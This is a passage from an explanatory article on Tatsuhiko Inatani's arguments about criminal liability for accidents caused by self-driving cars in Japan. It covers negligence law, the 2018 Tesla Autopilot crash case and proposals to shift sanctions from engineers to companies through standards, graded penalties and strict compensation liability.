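# Tatsuhiko Inatani on criminal liability for harms caused by AI and autonomous systems

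## Inatani's work and the Japanese law of negligence

Tatsuhiko Inatani (稲谷龍彦) is a professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Law who works on criminal procedure, corporate crime and the legal treatment of artificial intelligence. Inatani argues that the Japanese law of criminal negligence, which focuses on individual carelessness, is poorly suited to accidents caused by AI systems, and that criminal law should put pressure on companies more than on their engineers. The main example is the self-driving car.

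Inatani came to the subject from criminal procedure. Kyoto University's profile page, *Inatani, Tatsuhiko*, lists an assistant professorship at Kyoto from 2008, research stays in Paris and Chicago, and the current chair from March 2021. Inatani published a book on privacy in criminal procedure in 2017 and, between 2017 and 2020, a series of articles in at least seven parts on agreements under which prosecutors hold off on trying a company. A 2018 talk, "Regulating AI Industry through Prosecution", already combined the two halves of the later argument, prosecution and AI regulation; it is recorded in the Japanese grants database (NII, *Iinatani Tatsuhiko* [sic]). Articles on criminal rules for AI-equipped machines and on liability for robot accidents followed in 2019 and 2020.

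Inatani's government work began in August 2019 with a Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) study group on governance for "Society 5.0", the official name for an economy in which physical and digital systems merge. Inatani co-wrote the group's three reports. The second, METI (2021), set out "agile governance", a form of regulation in which companies, government and others keep reassessing the risks, the rules and the goals themselves in a fast cycle. In April of that year, Inatani (稲谷, 2021) had already applied the idea to criminal justice in the slides *刑事法 ver. 2.0* ("criminal law version 2.0"), though their worked example is an outsider interfering with a self-driving system, not an ordinary crash. The same year, Inatani addressed car engineers in *Can Our Society Forgive a "Mistake" of Autonomous Systems?* In May 2021 Inatani spoke to the Criminal Law Society of Japan about corporate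 crime and negotiated agreements, but did not take part in a workshop there on AI and criminal law until June 2024. By then Inatani also sat on a Digital Agency panel on rules for self-driving cars, which had started work in December 2023.

### Two offences, and no company in the dock

Under Article 38 of Japan's Penal Code (as translated on the government's Japanese Law Translation site), an act without criminal intent goes unpunished unless a statute specially provides otherwise. Several articles do so for death and injury. Ordinary negligence brings only a fine, up to 300,000 yen for causing injury and 500,000 yen for causing death. Article 211 sets a much heavier penalty for professional negligence causing death or injury. Anyone who kills or injures by failing to take the care that their work demands faces up to five years' imprisonment or a fine of up to one million yen. "Professional"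 is a loose label, since the official translation uses "in the pursuit of social activities", which covers more than paid jobs.

A separate statute covers drivers, the *Act on Punishment of Acts Inflicting Death or Injury on Others* (2013, English version by Japanese Law Translation). Article 5 sets a maximum of seven years in prison for a person who causes death or injury by failing to take due care in driving. Parliament amended parts of the act in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but the changes concern the more serious crime of dangerous driving. The Ministry of Justice's comparison of the old and new text shows no change to Article 5.

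Either offence requires negligence, which means breach of a duty to avoid a harmful result that the person could concretely have foreseen. The accused must have been able to foresee the harm with some specificity, not just know that machines sometimes go wrong, and must have been able to prevent it. The breach must also have caused the death or injury. *自動運転車による事故と刑事責任* (Imai 2021), a criminal lawyer's study of accidents with self-driving cars, describes the method that courts and most scholars follow, which is to identify the breach of duty first and then ask whether the danger contained in that breach is the one that materialised.

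Nakagawa (中川), in *自動運転をめぐる法的責任*, a set of lecture slides on liability for automated driving, contrasts the role of fault in civil and criminal law. Under civil law, anyone who has a vehicle operated for their own purposes must compensate victims practically without regard to fault, and compulsory insurance backs this liability. Criminal law still requires fault, for drivers and for everyone else.

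A prosecutor who cannot find a careless individual cannot charge the company instead. Negligence in this sense depends on what somebody could have foreseen and done, and lawyers read the offences in the Penal Code as applying to human beings. A company can be punished only where the legislature has made an exception by statute. It usually does so with a "dual liability" clause (両罰規定), which lets a court fine a company alongside the employee who broke the statute in the course of its business. Such clauses are common in regulatory statutes, but there is none for Article 211, so a carmaker's employees can be prosecuted under that article but the carmaker cannot.

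A case about Mitsubishi trucks illustrates who can be convicted of professional negligence. A wheel hub fractured on the road, and the wheel came off and struck pedestrians, causing death and injury. On 8 February 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two managers from the quality assurance department. By Imai's account, the court reasoned that when the company dealt with an earlier, similar accident, there were already objective grounds to suspect that the hubs were too weak. More failures were to be expected, and any of them was likely to be serious. Only the company had the accident data, and the two managers were responsible for quality, so they had a duty to initiate a recall. Imai's own interpretation is that how easily they could have done so mattered most.

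### The Tesla crash of 2018

Japanese regulators grade automated driving on a scale from the engineering body SAE. *Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by the law firm City-Yuwa Partners, explains that at Levels 1 and 2 the system only assists a human driver. At Level 3 the system drives within set conditions while a human stays ready to take over. At Level 4 it drives within set conditions without a human driver, and at Level 5 it does so without those conditions. The Tesla in the 2018 crash was a Level 2 car.

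On the afternoon of 29 April 2018, a van braked hard for a traffic jam on the Tomei Expressway, near the Ebina service area, and a motorcyclist ran into it. A friend riding alongside stopped and got the fallen rider to a safer place at the roadside. A few minutes later, at about 14:49, a Tesla Model X running on Autopilot hit the friend's stationary motorcycle. The motorcycle flew up and knocked the friend down as it landed, and the Tesla then ran the friend over. According to Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle*, a car ahead of the Tesla had just changed lanes to avoid the scene. The Tesla failed to detect what was ahead and sped up from about 13 km/h, roughly 46 metres from the motorcycle, to a top speed of 38 km/h.

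The driver admitted being asleep. The defence argued that this had made no difference. It said that Autopilot had steered and braked safely for five minutes, then abruptly stopped detecting vehicles just before the crash, and that this failure was the real cause.

The Yokohama District Court rejected the defence on 31 March 2020. It held that the driver had a duty to stop driving from 14:44, when drowsiness made it hard to watch the road. Prosecutors had mainly argued that the duty arose at about 14:37, when the driver began to feel drowsy, but the driver had chatted with a passenger for three minutes after that. The court conceded that an accident was not especially likely at 14:44 with Autopilot on, but it found the danger foreseeable because the manual required constant attention, the driver had heard that preventing accidents was basically the driver's responsibility, and the system clearly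 could not handle everything.

At this step, the court required the driver to have foreseen only that something the system could not handle might come up while nobody was watching, not that a car would accelerate into a parked motorcycle.

The court found that an attentive driver would have seen the danger before the Tesla was within about 19 metres of the motorcycle, and could have braked in time. On causation, the judges accepted that the system had behaved in an unintended way and that the accident might have been less grave without the acceleration. But the duty to stop existed to guard against the system behaving in unintended ways while the driver slept, so the accident resulted from the danger that the breach created. The court sentenced the driver to three years' imprisonment, suspended for five years.

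Nobody had to decide whether the Tesla was defective, and Kitazaki and colleagues note that it remained unclear whether the missed detection was a malfunction or a limit of the system. The victim's family sued Tesla in California, but the court dismissed the case because Japan was the more suitable forum.

Imai objects that the court chose the sleeping driver over the misbehaving software without weighing one against the other, and proposes Bayes' theorem as the scale. The quantity of interest is the probability of sleep given the rider's death:

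P(sleep | death) = P(death | sleep) × P(sleep) / P(death)

With invented inputs, including a 40% prior for sleep and 20% for malfunction, Imai gets 0.60 and is willing to speak of causation. Two other sets of inputs yield 0.53 and 0.50, and there Imai sees reasonable doubt. Those two figures are mistaken, because they give the probability of sleep given the acceleration. Given the death, the same inputs yield 0.45 and 0.42. More importantly, the formula estimates the probability that the driver was asleep, a fact nobody disputed. The court needed to know whether an awake driver would have prevented the death, and the finding about the 19 metres answers that. Both the sleep and the software can be causes. Imai's concern about fairness, that a driver can end up blamed for the machine's share as well, does not depend on the arithmetic.

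Civil courts can divide liability among the parties. Kitazaki and colleagues staged a mock civil trial in December 2022 over a fictional crash involving a Level 2 vehicle. The mock court assigned 60% of the responsibility to the driver and 40% to the manufacturer and dealer, who had explained the system's limits poorly. A criminal court can reflect shared blame in the sentence, but it cannot divide guilt by percentage.

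### Taking the driver away

At Level 4, nobody in the car has to stay awake. Since 1 April 2023, the Road Traffic Act has allowed "specified automated operation" and excluded it from the legal definition of driving. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, based on an operation plan, and must appoint a trained supervisor who rides along or watches remotely. City-Yuwa Partners point out that the supervisor needs no driving licence, because they are not driving. Level 4 shuttle buses carried visitors to the Osaka Expo in 2025, partly on ordinary roads.

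Article 5 punishes a lack of care in driving, so if nobody is driving it probably has nobody to apply to. If such a vehicle kills someone, the offence left for a prosecutor is professional negligence, and the people left are these:

- Engineers who wrote or trained the driving software. Imai would place a duty to improve it in advance on whoever can do so most cheaply, which for a flaw in the algorithm means its author.
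- Quality managers at the manufacturer, in the position of the two Mitsubishi defendants. The case against them would turn on earlier incident reports and a recall that never came.
- Remote supervisors, who must respond when the system cannot cope, for instance when a police officer directs traffic by hand. They come closest to the sleeping Tesla driver, except that one person may be watching more than one vehicle. In a 2018 trial in the town of Eiheiji, a single remote driver handled two.
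- Managers at the operator, who are responsible for keeping the vehicle maintained and within its permitted conditions.
- Staff at suppliers of sensors, maps and other components. The first Level 3 car on sale in Japan could drive itself only while it received correct positioning data from a high-definition map and satellites, so a fatal error need not start at the carmaker.

Most of these people would be accused of failing to act long before the accident and far from where it happened. Nakagawa considers it difficult to convict a manufacturer's staff.

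How much care does the law ask of an engineer? Imai borrows an answer from the economics of civil liability. A developer should keep spending on safety as long as

marginal cost of precaution < marginal reduction in (probability × damage)

or, in plain terms, as long as another yen of precaution removes more than a yen of expected harm. If the developer took every care that the technology of the day allowed, Imai finds no civil negligence, and therefore no criminal negligence either. This is a scholar's proposal, and the Yokohama court did not reason that way.

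Criminal lawyers have an older idea for the same problem, called permitted risk. Under this idea, people are not punished for harm caused by a socially useful activity if they keep its risks within accepted limits. Carmakers know that some of their cars will kill people, yet selling cars is not a crime. The Penal Code has no article on permitted risk as such. The closest is Article 35, which exempts acts done in the pursuit of lawful business.

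The doctrine requires somebody to set the accepted limits. For a machine, one way to do that is a performance standard, which sets the level of safety a product must reach and leaves the technical means to the maker. Such a standard might require a car to stop for a pedestrian who steps out at a given distance, without prescribing cameras or radar. Japan already has binding safety standards for automated driving equipment, and a vehicle that fails them may not use the road. But Article 211 contains no defence for an engineer whose product met the standards. A court could treat compliance as evidence of due care and still find that the engineer's work required more care.

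## Why individual negligence fits AI accidents poorly

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car has passed every official test and holds its safety certificate. A pedestrian crosses the road carrying a large white board. The car's software classifies the board as part of a roadside sign, so the car does not brake, and the pedestrian dies. The police suspect professional negligence and start by investigating the manufacturer's quality manager, who approved the software for release.

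The maker has 1,000 of these cars on the road, and each drives 50,000 km a year. Earlier operation points to one serious accident per 10 million km. These numbers are invented too. The expected number of serious accidents is

(1,000 × 50,000 km) ÷ 10,000,000 km = 5 a year

and the quality manager knew it on the day of the release. Did the manager foresee this death?

### One death, two descriptions

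Inatani addresses this question in the annex to a written opinion (*意見書*, 2023) for the first meeting of the Digital Agency panel. The likely suspect there is also a quality manager at the manufacturer. Inatani points out that it remains quite unclear how concrete foresight must be for negligence. An AI driving system behaves probabilistically, so its makers know that it will cause accidents at some rate but never know in advance what it will misidentify. Somebody is always liable if a court stresses the known accident rate, but nobody ever is if it stresses that the specific error was unknown.

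The hypothetical fleet shows how much the two descriptions differ. If serious accidents happen independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99.3%.

| What the manager had to foresee | Chance, as seen on release day |
|---|---|
| A serious accident somewhere in the fleet this year | 99.3% |
| A serious accident involving this particular car this year | 0.5% |
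| A serious accident on this particular 5 km trip | 1 in 2 million |
| This pedestrian, with this board, mistaken for a sign | Nobody could have named it |

Every row of the table accurately describes the same event. A prosecutor will rely on the rows near the top, and a defence lawyer on those near the bottom.

Neither the general nor the specific description separates careful makers from careless ones. On the general description, a manager's exposure depends heavily on the size of the fleet. If the engineers halve the accident rate, the expected number of serious accidents is still 2.5 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 92%. If they make the cars ten times safer and the company then sells ten times as many, the expected number is back at five. On the specific description, a maker who skipped half the tests is as safe from conviction as one who ran them all, since neither foresaw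 the white board.

Inatani's "always" and "never" are both a little too strong. Foreseeability is only one element of the offence, and the prosecutor must also name something the manager should have done. The prosecutor can always say that the manager should have kept the cars off the road, but whether the manager had a duty to do that depends on how much risk society accepts from useful machines, which an analysis of foresight cannot settle. The "never" is wrong once similar problems have occurred. If the company had already received three reports of cars mistaking people with large flat objects for signs, the manager could have foreseen this type of accident without foreseeing this pedestrian. The two Mitsubishi managers were in roughly that position. The instability is therefore greatest for the first accident of its kind.

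Japanese courts have sometimes accepted a general description of what a defendant had to foresee, as the Yokohama court did with the sleeping Tesla driver. The Supreme Court went further in a decision of 14 March 1989. A speeding driver had crashed, killing people who had climbed into the back of the truck without permission, and the court found the deaths foreseeable by defining what the driver had to foresee in abstract terms. The panel's chair later asked how this decision could apply to a programmer, who cannot foresee the circumstances of an accident at the time of programming. Imai (今井, 2024) replied by tying foresight to a calculation of expected damage. But a court would have grounds to treat the quality manager differently from the two drivers, because the manager approved a car that had passed its tests, while both drivers did something plainly dangerous on the day of the crash.

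Another panel member, Fujita, described a similar split, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Sub-Working Group on the Study of Social Rules for automated driving vehicles* (2023). A system that greatly reduces accidents looks safe before one happens, but afterwards a judge may ask whether a human who drove that way would have been careless. The two views can easily conflict, since the invented fleet might have half the accident rate of human drivers and still kill someone whom any attentive human would have seen.

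The same difficulty arises outside Japan. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) compares legal models from Singapore, France and the United Kingdom, and it too considers whether the accused in a self-driving car case must have foreseen the specific dynamics of the crash or only a general risk of harm. Giannini and Kwik use "negligence failures" for situations in which risk-taking, foreseeability and awareness no longer lead to a person a court can hold liable. They also warn of scapegoating and reject permanent human oversight as a crude fix that often cancels the benefits of automation.

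### Does the uncertainty deter developers?

Inatani expects the instability to have a strong chilling effect on the makers of AI systems. An engineer who knows what the law requires can comply and stop worrying. But if the result depends on which description a prosecutor or judge prefers, taking more care adds little protection, and the only sure way to avoid prosecution is not to release the product. Engineers also face the risk of prison personally, whereas their employer can pay damages for them.

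The government has adopted much of this view. The Digital Agency's slides *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方について* (デジタル庁, 2024) describe unclear liability for driverless accidents as an obstacle to innovation. For example, safety rules require that a car cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable accident, but makers cannot tell when they have met that requirement. Foreseeability is therefore a problem in the safety rules that apply before an accident, as well as in judging negligence afterwards. At the panel's first meeting, Hatano, from the carmakers' association, asked for a finite list of reasonably foreseeable accidents, fearing that makers would otherwise analyse risks forever and produce nothing.

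There is less evidence that anybody has held back. The main example came from Taro Kono, then the digital minister, who opened that meeting on 25 December 2023. A self-driving vehicle had been in a collision in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Olympics. He said the pursuit of responsibility had dragged on for an extremely long time and development was already suffering. He was repeating what others had said, and he named no company that had dropped or delayed a project.

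Later in the meeting, Sato, a legal practitioner on the panel, gave a calmer account, though not in direct reply to Kono. Sato said that because negligence is hard to prove, officers and employees of carmakers have been held liable only in extreme cases, such as the concealment of a recall. Opaque AI systems should make negligence even harder to prove. Yoshikai, a former prosecutor, agreed that the bar is high, and expected charges in such complex accidents only where somebody's judgement had clearly fallen below the general level of safety in the industry.

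Kono and Sato can both be right, because an investigation can do damage even without a conviction. Suda, a mechanical engineer who had investigated several rail accidents, told the panel about an automated train on Yokohama's Seaside Line that ran in the wrong direction and crashed, injuring passengers. The police referred an employee of the manufacturer and that employee's boss to prosecutors. A referral is not a charge, but most engineers would take it seriously. Yoshikai emphasized restraint but wanted investigation and prosecution to remain possible in every case for the time being.

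If the police investigate each serious accident involving the fleet, the manager can expect five investigations a year. If one investigation in a hundred ends in a conviction, another invented figure, the manager can expect one conviction in twenty years. A lawyer who counts only convictions will think the manager's fear is exaggerated, but the manager has to answer detectives' questions every year. In that case, a clearer definition of foreseeability will reassure developers only if it also ends investigations sooner.

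Even so, the deterrence claim remains a plausible guess, supported by one accident and some professional experience. The Osaka Expo shuttles ran with Article 211 unchanged, so fear of liability does not stop everyone. Some fear is also useful, since it may make a quality manager delay a release that needs more testing. Inatani objects to excessive deterrence, but nobody on the panel proposed a way to measure how much is excessive. Yoshikai did identify the developers most likely to suffer from it, those who try technology beyond the general level of the industry, because a test based on that level gives them little guidance.

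### Interacting systems and company culture

Now suppose the car gets reports of pedestrians on the crossing from a smart traffic signal. The signal's operator has just installed an update that delays each report by half a second, which is within the signal's specification. The carmaker has tuned its software to rely on these reports. Both products work as their makers promised, and together they cause the death. Neither the quality manager nor the signal's operator knew what the other side had done.

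Inatani expects more accidents of this kind in Japan's planned "Society 5.0", where cars, drones, buildings and roads will connect and disconnect quickly. In *人・法・ロボット* ("Humans, law, robots"), an article for robotics researchers, Inatani (2023) uses the term "system risks" for the risks created by unexpected interactions between the parts. Designers have trouble foreseeing these risks, partly because software can change how the components behave after release. The number of combinations also grows fast. Twenty connected systems form 190 pairs, not counting different software versions.

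Someone may still be to blame for such accidents. Takahashi, a panel member who had long represented the families of crime victims, brought up the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because the agency worked in metric units and its contractor did not. Takahashi considered this failure between two organisations an ordinary human error that people could have foreseen and avoided. Inatani's argument is more convincing where no single person has the information or authority to check both sides, as with the car and the signal. Inatani gives no example of a fatal accident that happened this way, so it is unclear how common such accidents will be.

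The other system-level argument is that unsafe products come less often from one malicious employee than from weak governance, ineffective compliance programmes and a culture that lets people take safety lightly. Inatani infers this from scandals over concealed recalls and falsified quality data. Suppose a quality manager asked for another month of testing and three superiors made it clear that the launch date would not move. A court can convict the manager, but the successor will work under the same superiors, with launch dates that are just as fixed.

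This argument and the one about interacting systems cover different accidents. This one applies to companies that knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, and in those companies some individuals usually did know something. Sato's extreme cases are of this kind, and the present law can reach them. Corporate scandals therefore show that prosecuting individuals is not enough, because the company that shaped their choices is left out of the criminal case. They do not show that prosecuting individuals is wrong. Yoshikai made a similar point from a prosecutor's experience. Inatani relies on the general pattern of such scandals and does not count how many had a single culprit.

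### Humans as masters of things

These practical arguments rest on a theory about people and machines. In the robotics article, Inatani traces modern law to an idealised individual who can use reason to work out what is right and free will to choose it. On this view, humans control things, so if a thing causes harm, some human must have failed to control it, and the lawyer's job is to find out who. For the driverless car, the search ends with a quality manager who was far from the crossing and did not know about the white board.

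Inatani thinks individual negligence rests on a wrong picture of people as well as machines. Cognitive scientists keep finding that human judgement errs in systematic ways, and that the surrounding machines and environment strongly influence it. If relying on a machine makes its user complacent and the user makes an obvious mistake, Inatani argues that punishing the user for failing to exercise reason and free will independently of the machine does nothing to improve the system and may make it worse. Inatani instead proposes thinking of people and robots as companions who shape each other, like people and dogs.

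Inatani developed the theory in a research project on legal responsibility in a "multi-species" society, which ran from January 2020 to September 2023. The term "multi-species" comes from anthropologists who study how humans and other species shape the world together, and Inatani's team counted autonomous machines among the species. In the project's final report, *マルチ・スピーシーズ社会における法的責任分配原理*, the team argues that existing law recognises only subjects, who act, and objects, which subjects use. When a machine influences its user without the user noticing, a court can treat the user as the subject and demand that the user overcome the influence, or treat the designer as the subject and demand that the designer predict every such influence. The team considers both demands impossible to meet, and expects that punishing people for failing to meet them will discourage people from using and developing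 the machines.

*Legal Being* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, rejects the idea that the law should stop treating machines as mere objects by making them legal persons with duties of their own. It argues that this would keep the "humanism" that caused the problem, because it only moves the robot from the class of things that obey to the class of beings that reason and choose. The chapter instead introduces the concept of "legal being", which would let lawmakers assign liability strategically. They would presumably ask which assignment works best, without first finding out who was really in control. Inatani used the same concept in a 2022 Japanese article, "'Legal being' and 'legal subject'", and probably wrote the chapter, but the publisher's page names only Yueh-Hsuan Weng and Ugo Pagallo, two of the handbook's editors.

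The case against negligence needs rather little of this theory. The problem of the two descriptions comes from the statistics of the fleet, so it arises even if the quality manager is perfectly rational and has complete free will. Criminal lawyers can also reply that they never required complete mastery; the Yokohama court, for example, asked the Tesla driver only to pull over. The theory matters more for what should replace the present law, because it removes the assumption that some person is responsible for every accident and that the courts must identify them.

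### What the project measured

The team had planned driving-simulator experiments with colleagues at Cardiff University, but moved the work online because of the pandemic. Their most relevant experiment concerned the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to overlook a target because it seldom appears. They tested how people search for rare targets, whether age matters and whether an intervention helps, and won a prize from the Japanese Society for Cognitive Psychology in 2022. In the project's report for fiscal 2022, they give no error rates, but they call the effect extremely robust and conclude that it is unrealistic, and even risky, to rely on humans to directly control the dangers of highly autonomous machines.

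The finding is discouraging for the fleet. A remote supervisor who watches one car all year will see a serious accident about once in 200 years, and one who watches ten cars will see one about every 20 years. Supervisors of safer cars get even less practice. This is a good reason not to make a safety system or a criminal charge depend on the supervisor's constant vigilance. The finding is less relevant to the quality manager, who has time to think before making decisions.

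The team also worked with Cardiff to compare how people in Japan and Britain assign blame for accidents with self-driving cars. British respondents blamed a few fairly clear causes, while Japanese respondents also blamed less obvious ones and assigned more blame overall. The team suspects that the Japanese answers reflect hindsight bias, which makes an accident look more predictable once it has happened. If prosecutors and judges share that bias, they will lean towards the general description, under which somebody must have foreseen the death. However, the researchers did not test prosecutors or judges, and they do not report how much more blame the Japanese respondents assigned.

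In another experiment, participants played a repeated game against a human, a robot or a computer. In each round, both players chose either to ask for a lot or to give way. If both asked for a lot, they were fined, and if both gave way, they got nothing. If they chose differently, the one who had asked for a lot took the reward. The researchers arranged the game so that participants always lost, then asked them how much the failure was their own fault and how much it was their opponent's. Participants shifted more blame onto the human than onto the machines, with no significant difference between the robot and the computer. The researchers attribute this to people expecting a fellow human to give way sometimes but not expecting the same decency from a machine. The result fits the worry that a person will get the blame after an accident. But the human opponents made their own choices in the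 game, so they are a poor model for a manager who approved some software months earlier.

An online survey of about 3,000 people covered trust as well as blame. Respondents imagined that large numbers of fully self-driving cars would be on Japanese roads within a year, and rated their own chance of using one from zero to ten. Older respondents answered zero more often. Trust in the technology differed little by age, and most trust ratings were near the middle of the scale.

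The team had also hoped to build a mathematical model precise enough to predict the effects of legal reforms. They ran fewer experiments than planned and got only as far as trial simulations, which included variables such as how much unintended behaviour people will tolerate from a machine. They still concluded that present law distributes responsibility badly, but this conclusion rests more on the theory and the legal difficulty with foreseeability than on the data.

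## The proposal to move criminal pressure from engineers to companies

Inatani would stop making guilt depend on what a quality manager foresaw. In the opinion and annex of December 2023, Inatani proposed protecting individuals whose product met an official safety standard. Companies would face severe sanctions for supplying unsafe products or lying about them, but prosecutors or regulators would hold off on sanctions if the company disclosed what it knew, repaired the product and reformed itself. Inatani wanted most of this in place within two to three years.

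### Protection for engineers who meet the standard

Inatani proposes that regulators set the limits of permitted risk through performance standards and that specialist bodies certify cars against them. If a car that meets the standard kills a pedestrian, society has already accepted the risk that remained, so a court should not punish an engineer or manager for the death. Nobody then has to decide whether to describe what the manager foresaw in general or specific terms. Inatani acknowledges that scholars dispute how far permitted risk extends, but argues that it should cover at least this case.

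Inatani thought guidelines could achieve this quickly, before the rest of the reform. Guidelines can influence prosecutors, but a judge who reads Article 211 differently could still convict. A statutory defence would therefore protect developers better.

Prosecutors could still charge anyone who knowingly supplied a substandard system. The outcome is less clear for an engineer who carelessly lets a car fall below the standard without noticing. Permitted risk would not protect that engineer, because the car failed the standard, and Article 211 still applies. In slides for the panel in 2024, Inatani summarized its discussions as tying negligence itself to the standard, which regulators would update after accidents and near misses. That would make a careless engineer's liability more predictable, but not necessarily less likely.

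### Sanctions that reward candour

Companies would face heavy sanctions for supplying vehicles that fail the standard, for making false statements in certification, and for obstructing or refusing to cooperate with a safety investigation. Inatani would extend the sanctions for unsafe vehicles to other businesses that materially contributed to the lack of safety.

Heavy sanctions alone can backfire. A carmaker holds almost all the evidence about its cars' performance, and it risks a fine, bad publicity and the loss of its certification if it reports a defect. Harsher penalties therefore give it a stronger reason to hide the evidence, which Inatani, following the American legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, calls the "perverse effect".

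Suppose that the authorities discover one hidden defect in five, and that the fine F is the same however they learn of it. A company that reports the defect pays F for certain, and a company that hides it expects to pay 0.2F. The expected saving from hiding is

F − 0.2F = 0.8F

With a fine of 1 billion yen, hiding saves 800 million. If parliament raises the fine to 5 billion, hiding saves 4 billion.

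Inatani would therefore make the sanction depend on the company's candour. It would be lightest for a company that reports a problem promptly, and heavier for one that hides it briefly or for a long time before reporting. A company that waits until somebody exposes the problem would pay still more, and most of all if it then refuses to cooperate. As a minimum, Inatani wants the penalty for late reporting to exceed the cost of reporting and of the internal investigation it requires. But that is enough only if the authorities always find out. If prompt reporting costs 300 million yen in all and the chance of discovery is 20%, hiding must cost more than

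300 million ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 billion yen

Japanese fines are low by this measure. A 2023 amendment raised the maximum corporate fine under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act from 300 million yen to 1 billion, according to METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), the latest report of the study group that includes Inatani. American courts can instead fine a company up to twice what it gained or what others lost.

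Inatani would require a company that wants its prosecution deferred to hand over safety data, help investigators find any individual who knowingly caused the problem, fix the driving system, and reform its governance, compliance and culture. The agreement could also include compensation for victims. If the company broke the agreement, the authorities would prosecute it, seek a substantial fine and cancel its certification.

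For serious cases of concealment, Inatani later added a published reform plan and an independent monitor, such as a lawyer, whom the company would have to pay. The publicity is supposed to help the company, because customers cannot easily tell whether a disgraced carmaker has changed, and an official assurance may restore its reputation faster than its own promises would. The 2024 version of the proposal relied mainly on administrative surcharges, which could create the same graded incentive without a criminal trial.

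### The American model

The deferral comes from the United States, where a company is criminally liable for offences its employees commit in connection with its business, whatever the reason. As Inatani describes the system, a conviction can bring enormous fines and the loss of licences, but prosecutors publish guidelines promising better treatment to companies that report themselves. For some offences, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of the sanction. On a sanction of 1.5 billion yen, one employee would receive 150 to 450 million yen. Such rewards make it riskier for a company to hide an offence. If they raised the chance of discovery in the example from 20% to 50%, a sanction of just over 600 million yen would be enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding.

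METI explains that if a company breaches a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors can resume the case and expect an easy conviction, because the company has already admitted the facts. Prosecutors use these agreements partly because large companies are hard to investigate from outside. Iwao (2022), in *アメリカ合衆国における検察官の訴追裁量の特徴と問題点*, a study of American prosecutors' discretion, points out that responsibility in a very large company is so dispersed that investigators struggle even to identify the offender.

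Japan already has an "agreement system" under its Code of Criminal Procedure, which lets a suspect or defendant help prosecutors with somebody else's case in return for lenient treatment in their own. It covers only listed offences, mainly financial and drug crimes, and professional negligence is not among them. A company can use the system to trade evidence against its employees for leniency, whereas a DPA settles the company's own case and commits it to reform. Sugiura, in *企業不正行為と司法取引*, an article on corporate misconduct and plea bargaining written after parliament passed the Japanese law in May 2016, notes that the law's designers studied American plea bargaining closely but did not discuss DPAs.

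A more basic obstacle is that Article 211 does not apply to companies, so until Japan creates corporate liability, there is no prosecution of a company to defer.

METI also warns against copying only the bargain between prosecutor and company. American DPAs depend on broad criminal liability, very large fines, rewards for whistleblowers, published prosecution guidelines, and attorney-client privilege, which makes it easier for a company to investigate itself with its lawyers. One view in the study group was that a Japanese DPA would require severe criminal liability for everyone connected with an accident. Such liability would be much wider than the list of corporate wrongs in Inatani's 2023 opinion, and it probably wouldn't reassure developers unless individuals had reliable protection.

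Britain has also had to widen corporate liability to make DPAs useful. It introduced them in a 2013 statute, which requires a court to approve each one, and has since extended "failure to prevent" offences, under which a company can be liable for not stopping certain crimes by its people. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the authorities demand safety information from self-driving companies, and METI suggests that a company that withheld it might be liable for failing to prevent fraud.

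### Who pays for the harm

Criminal sanctions are only part of a company's incentive to prevent harm. The incentive also depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose a software fix costs 80 million yen and would prevent 100 million yen of expected harm. Society gains 20 million yen from the fix, but the company gains that amount only if it would otherwise pay for the harm. If the victims or their insurers would pay instead, the company loses 80 million yen by making the fix.

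Present civil law may shift too little of the harm to the maker. If p is the chance that somebody proves a defect and recovers the full amount from the maker, the fix pays only when

p × 100 million > 80 million, or p > 0.8

Proof is difficult when the product is an AI system that will always make some mistakes. Inatani adds that an insurer has no reason to pursue a claim against the maker if it would cost more than it recovers.

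Inatani therefore proposes strict compensation liability, under which the maker pays for the harm whether or not there was negligence or a defect. The maker would then follow Imai's rule for how much to spend on precautions in its own interest, without a court having to work out how much care was enough. Inatani did not want to define a defect simply as a failure to meet the performance standard, because a maker that owed nothing once its car had passed would have no financial reason to make the 80 million yen fix. But if the fix cost 120 million yen, a strictly liable maker would leave the car as it was and compensate the victims. This result is consistent with Inatani's scheme, which is meant to achieve the best balance of costs and benefits rather than zero accidents.

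The calculation assigns a monetary value to deaths, which companies are reluctant to do in writing. In a second opinion, in January 2024, Inatani asked the panel to consider the "value of a statistical life", a figure that economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay 30,000 yen to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is 300 million yen. He argued that the law should not treat a company as suspect merely for making such calculations.

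The panel was considering less radical options. The Digital Agency's *第5回事務局資料* (2024), a secretariat paper, lists three:

- End or weaken the strict liability of whoever has the vehicle operated, and put the burden of proof about defects on the maker.
- Excuse both operator and maker if the car met the standard, and compensate victims from a public fund that makers pay into.
- Keep the present law, but make it easier for operators to recover money from makers.

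The paper reports the view that putting the burden of proof on makers would motivate them most. With a public fund, safety would depend on the regulations, which could be too lax to protect people or strict enough to delay the technology. Strict compensation liability goes further than any of these options, since the maker pays even when the car has no defect and meets every standard.

The one exception would be for a maker that proves it searched properly for a risk and still missed it. A company cannot price a risk it has not found, and Inatani worries that making it pay for such risks would lead it to spend too much on searching and delay useful products. The maker would compensate the victim at once, and a public scheme would reimburse it after a committee of experts accepted the exemption.

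METI limits the exemption to "unknown unknowns", so it does not cover a hazard that the maker knew about but could not remedy. The experts must still judge the maker's care, but they ask only whether it looked for risks properly, not whether it could have prevented the accident. The exemption also gives companies a reason to claim that they did not know about a hazard, which is why Inatani's scheme needs severe penalties for lying about safety.

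METI adds that a small company may be unable to pay large claims, and that even listed Japanese companies tend to avoid risk. It recommends insurance with premiums based on each company's actual risk, perhaps measured with live data from its systems. If every maker paid the same premium, insurance would weaken the incentive that strict liability was meant to create.

### One agency and shared accident data

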